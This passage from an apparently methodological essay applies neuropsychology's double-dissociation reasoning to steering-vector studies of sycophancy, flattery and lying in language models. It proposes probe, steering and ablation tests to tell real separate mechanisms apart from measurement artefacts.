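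Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment with a simpler network. They made 100 damaged copies by removing between 10% and 80% of the connections from spelling to meaning, chosen at random. Most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones, so damage to one set of connections was enough to produce both halves of a double dissociation. Bullinaria's warning might apply here, since the network had only 51 units for spelling and 113 for meaning.

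These results depend partly on looking at extreme cases. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the tails of a bell curve. If random damage affects two abilities by varying amounts, a few cases will show a large difference one way and a few the other way. Single-patient case studies are vulnerable to this because doctors tend to report the most striking cases.

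Researchers who try many layers and report the most selective one take a similar risk. Suppose that steering at any layer raises flattery and sycophantic agreement equally, from 30% to 40%, and that each rate is estimated from 100 separate prompts. Each measured change then has a standard error of about 7 points. By chance, flattery would appear to rise by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as agreement in about one layer in seven, and the reverse would happen equally often. In a 30-layer model, around four layers would look selective for flattery and around four for agreement. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the layer with one set of prompts and measuring selectivity with another, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did when they measured steering on held-out prompts.

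A system may also have distinct parts that dissociations don't reveal. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports an experiment that damaged the components of a simple electrical system whose structure was known in advance. It found that double dissociations typically would not reveal a system's modules.

Davies argues that double dissociations have value as evidence but should never have been treated as proof, because scientists infer the best explanation of their evidence, which is seldom the only possible one. K.F.'s case mattered because the leading theory could not explain it well and a rival could. Selective steering likewise supports separate mechanisms to the extent that a single dial, a shared process with separate ends, and luck each explain the particular result poorly.

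Davies also repeats an example of Shallice's in which even a perfect double dissociation marks no real boundary. One patient has a blind spot 9° from the centre of vision and sees normally at 15°, and another has the reverse. These cases don't show that the brain has separate systems for 9° and 15°, since the visual field is continuous. Directions for neighbouring topics of harm might be like this. Selective steering at two points would show that the points differ, but not that there is a natural boundary between them.

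### Tests that would tell the readings apart

Testing two behaviours with two vectors leaves most of these explanations open, so a good experiment measures many behaviours at once. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for general abilities. It identified the neurons most selective for each of 46 tasks in six models, switched them off, and measured the effect on every other task. Performance fell 10.3 times as much on tasks in the same domain as on tasks in other domains, where it fell 2.5% on average. Switching off neurons for language introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning, while switching off neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The effects were similar across the models.

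A similar grid for sycophancy, lying or harm would have a row for each subtype that researchers disturb and a column for each one that they measure, with look-alikes such as honest mistakes, deserved praise or harmless requests on the same topic as extra columns. Five tests on such a grid would separate unrelated kinds, species of one kind, parts of one process, and artefacts of measurement:

1. Train a probe on all the subtypes except one, giving each subtype its own comparison replies, and test it on the one left out. Unrelated kinds should score about 0.5. Species of one kind should score higher, while look-alikes score low and a classifier that reads only the text does no better than chance.
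2. Average the directions of the training subtypes and steer with the average. In the tiny model, the average of twenty directions has a cosine of 0.83 with the shared signal, compared with 0.32 for a single direction. If the subtypes are species, the one left out should change and the look-alikes should not. If the subtypes are unrelated, the one left out should respond no more than it does to random directions of the same length.
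3. Steer with the rest of each subtype's direction, after projecting out the average, at several moderate strengths. Unrelated kinds and species should both show a crossover in the resulting rates. If all the rates lie on one rising curve, the apparent subtypes may differ only in how easily the model produces them.
4. Remove one signal at a time while the model produces a single subtype. If two signals are parts of one process, such as knowing the answer and contradicting it, removing either should stop the behaviour. If they belong to different kinds or species, the behaviour should survive the loss of the other's signal. A behaviour that survives both removals may have a back-up, so the researcher should also remove whatever takes over.
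5. Repeat the first four tests on the same model with rebalanced training examples, and then in other layers and in the attention heads. A split that disappears when only the examples change is an artefact of measurement. A split that appears in the heads but not in the residual stream, or the other way round, may be real but true of only one component.
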